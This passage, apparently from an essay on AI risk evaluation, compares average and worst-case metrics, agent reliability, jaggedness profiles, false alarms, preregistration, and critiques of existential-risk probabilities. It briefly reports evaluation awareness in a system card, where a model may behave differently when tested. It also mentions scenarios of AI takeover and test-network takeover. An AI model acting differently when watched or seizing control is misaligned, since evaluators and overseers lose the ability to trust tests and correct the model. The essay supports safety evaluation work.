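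Governments also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, which summarises the evidence but does not recommend policies. The report warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. This gap makes any probability a developer might report less reliable, whether or not the law requires one.

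### Developments since October

Developers have since tightened their precautions but have not adopted numerical limits on risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to public release. OpenAI now also uses *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

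OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, so low rates of misbehaviour in tests may be harder to interpret for the newer model.

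OpenAI's leaders have also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model passed a limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this requirement.

One basis for the limits would be *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is an average over all the test text, so it could barely change when a model learns a rare dangerous skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it also doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI therefore wants to combine it with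 other evaluations.

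## When is average performance the better guide?

Most users never encounter a rare dangerous skill, which an average such as perplexity can miss. They care more about how well a system does ordinary work and how often it makes ordinary mistakes.

### When small harms add up to more

Suppose people ask a model 100 million questions a year, and one answer in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs the user $50. The total loss is 100,000 × $50 = $5 million a year. Suppose the model also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss from the attack is $1 million a year, so ordinary mistakes cause five times as much expected harm.

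The answer reverses if the attack would cause more than $50 billion in damage, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $5 million. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight given to the attack, which lowers the threshold to about $25 billion.

The main reply is that developers can measure a 1 in 1,000 error rate from ordinary use, while the chance of the attack is mostly a guess. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, an attack would outweigh the errors once its damage passed $5 billion, so the $10 billion attack would be the larger danger.

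Small harms might also lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes *decisive* catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from *accumulative* ones, in which many lesser disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived.

Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have weakened trust and the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

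A small rise in average harm can matter a great deal when unrepaired damage accumulates. A society that can repair 10 units of damage a month keeps up if it suffers 9. If the damage rises to 11, one unit a month goes unrepaired, which adds up to 60 units after five years.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Another is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh responds that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. These replies make the scenario more plausible but don't establish how likely it is.

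The argument is a good reason to count frequent harms, but a model's average score wouldn't be enough to detect their build-up, because it leaves out how many people use the model and how the harms interact. Kasirzadeh recommends monitoring many sectors for accumulating damage while keeping central oversight of the most advanced systems.

### Reliability and adoption

Reliability largely determines how much work people can hand over to AI. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 AI agents in real or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for all agents.

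When a system has to complete a long chain of steps, a higher average success rate is worth more than an occasional brilliant success, which adds little value. Small gains in reliability at each step compound over the whole chain.

But two agents with the same average can differ in how useful they are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years. One of their measures is *consistency*. For a task with success rate p, it is

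(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each average 90%. One solves nine tasks out of ten every time and never solves the tenth, so its average consistency is 1. The other solves each task 90% of the time, so its average consistency is 0.64. An employer can avoid giving the first agent the tenth task, but has to check all of the second agent's work.

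An average can also mislead users if it covers the wrong mix of tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who crosses the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average.

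This is a reason to weight tasks by how often users face them, which still produces an average. Gans adds that users who can tell where a model is unreliable may benefit from it even if its average is too low to trust it blindly.

### Profiles across skills

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, proposes publishing a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses. For each skill, the profile gives

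z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these z-scores, so it is zero if the model has the same z-score relative to people on every skill. Morris and colleagues give an example with two skills.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
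| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The average shows that the newer model is better overall, while the profile shows that most of the gain came from visual reasoning. A buyer can use the profile to choose a model for a particular job. A worst-case result helps little here, because a model's ability to write one working cyberattack doesn't indicate how well it drafts letters.

Economists can use capability profiles to study which jobs AI might affect. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven models may complement workers, who do the tasks the model can't. A more even model might replace whole jobs once it becomes cheap enough. They have not tested this hypothesis.

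Their method caps z-scores at a value such as 3 so that one extreme skill doesn't dominate the index. This is a drawback for safety, because a model 8 standard deviations above the human average at hacking would get the same hacking score as one 3 above. Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both exceptional skills and the general level of ability, since a complex attack usually requires several skills.

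### False alarms and lucky scores

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If a developer delayed release after any alarm, it would delay about 87 of every 100 harmless models.

The most extreme of many noisy results tends to be less extreme when the test is repeated. Suppose 50 models each misbehave in 5% of runs, and an evaluator runs each one 100 times. The chance that at least one model misbehaves in 10 or more runs is about 76%. Since all the models have the same true rate, that model will misbehave in only five runs on average when the evaluator repeats the test. If the models differ, the highest observed rate usually reflects both a real difference and luck, and only the luck tends to disappear on retesting.

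The same thing happens when people rank models by their average scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) used half of each benchmark's tasks to pick the leading model and the other half to retest it. The first score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average.

Researchers corrected top models' scores by repeatedly drawing smaller random samples of tasks and ranking the models again. They measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full benchmark, then scaled this difference to the benchmark's full size. The correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks, it lowered the two joint leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, but seven of those increases were smaller than this correction.

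Luck can distort averages, but it usually has a larger relative effect on estimates of how often rare events happen, because there are fewer of them to count.

Preregistration reduces the problem by committing researchers to their tests and analysis before they see the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a preregistered study with 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras checked whether five exploratory findings would have changed if a simple keyword method had identified refusals. Four would have changed, and some of those would have reversed. Researchers who could choose a scoring method after seeing the results could therefore pick one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

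*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else discourages researchers from running many versions and reporting the best one. They can still explore the data if they label the results as exploratory. Some researchers disagree and think preregistration is pointless when experiments are this cheap and fast.

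Replication also reduces false alarms, although *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that independent replications are uncommon in AI. If an evaluator repeats every alarm with a fresh test that also has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that any of the 200 tests gives two false alarms is about 2%. But if each test detects a real danger 80% of the time, both will detect it 64% of the time.

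Human review can avoid some of those misses, because an expert can confirm a success from the record of the run. Failing to repeat an attack wouldn't prove that the first success was false, since a model with a 5% success rate can easily fail 20 times in a row.

How strict the tests should be depends on how harmful missed risks and false alarms are. A standard correction for 200 tests requires a result to have less than a 0.025% probability of arising by chance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that such corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model may be worse than a false alarm. It recommends reporting results with and without the correction. That is reasonable if an alarm leads first to more testing, but less so if it immediately leads to burdensome restrictions.

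### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. No past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe to estimate its probability from, and there is no reliable theory from which to calculate it. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact by combining data on thousands of small ones with a physical model.

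The remaining basis is expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

Those records are also poor evidence of skill at judging very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score higher.

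In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal also doubts that existing data can help, because deaths from today's AI would reveal little about the risks of future technology.

Restrictions can greatly disadvantage people who would benefit from AI, such as users of models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that supporters of restrictions should have to justify their estimates. They also reject policies justified by multiplying a guessed probability by an almost unlimited loss, which is known as the problem of fanaticism. They prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

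One answer is that an unreliable estimate isn't evidence that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and that claim needs evidence too. Another answer is that capability tests don't require forecasting human extinction. Evaluators can count how often a model takes over a test network, although the objection still applies to estimates of what attackers would do with the model.

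Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests showing uncertainty by reporting two numbers, *belief* and *plausibility*. Suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one face definitely has one, and its plausibility is 4/6, because four faces could. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence for that figure or almost no evidence either way. A government might act in the first case and fund research in the second. But reporting belief and plausibility doesn't settle how much precaution the government should take.

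The cost of a restriction often matters more than the exact probability of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a restriction would cost $500 million in lost benefits and prevent an attack that does $10 billion of damage. For a risk-neutral government, it is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 5%, so estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% don't settle the question. A $5 million safeguard that prevented the same attack would be worthwhile above 0.05%, which is lower than any of those estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive restrictions than against cheap safeguards, though cheap safeguards may not be enough.

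### Reporting both

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare, severe failures. They calculate a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with violations × average severity of those violations)

Even this score can hide important differences. With their severity weights, an agent that commits minor violations (0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits severe violations (1) in 1% of tasks. Evaluators should therefore publish the frequency and severity of violations as well as the combined score.

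A single number for overall safety has similar problems. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.879. Gringras concluded that the decision to release a model shouldn't be based on such a number.

A better report would show several results side by side, with the purpose of each. The figures below are invented, except those in the last two rows, which use Model B's severe task from the first section.

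| Result | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score on ordinary tasks, weighted by how often users do them | 88%, with an interval of 86% to 90% | Estimating what typical users gain |
| Spread across skills | 61% for scheduling, 97% for translation | Choosing which work to hand over |
| Spread across repeated attempts | Consistency of 0.7 | Deciding how much work to check |
| Success at the severe task | 1 in 20 attempts, with an interval of 0.13% to 25% | Deciding whether to test further or add safeguards |
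| Severity-weighted harm from one attempt at that task | 500 units, with a range of 13 to 2,500 | Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent |

Evaluators also need to specify what each result can establish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares current safety tests to early drug trials, when regulators sometimes accepted a small trial with no observed side effects as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led them to require larger trials with plans registered in advance.

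*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. For example, a developer could commit to adding safeguards if experts confirm even one success in 300 attempts at a severe task, regardless of the model's mean score.
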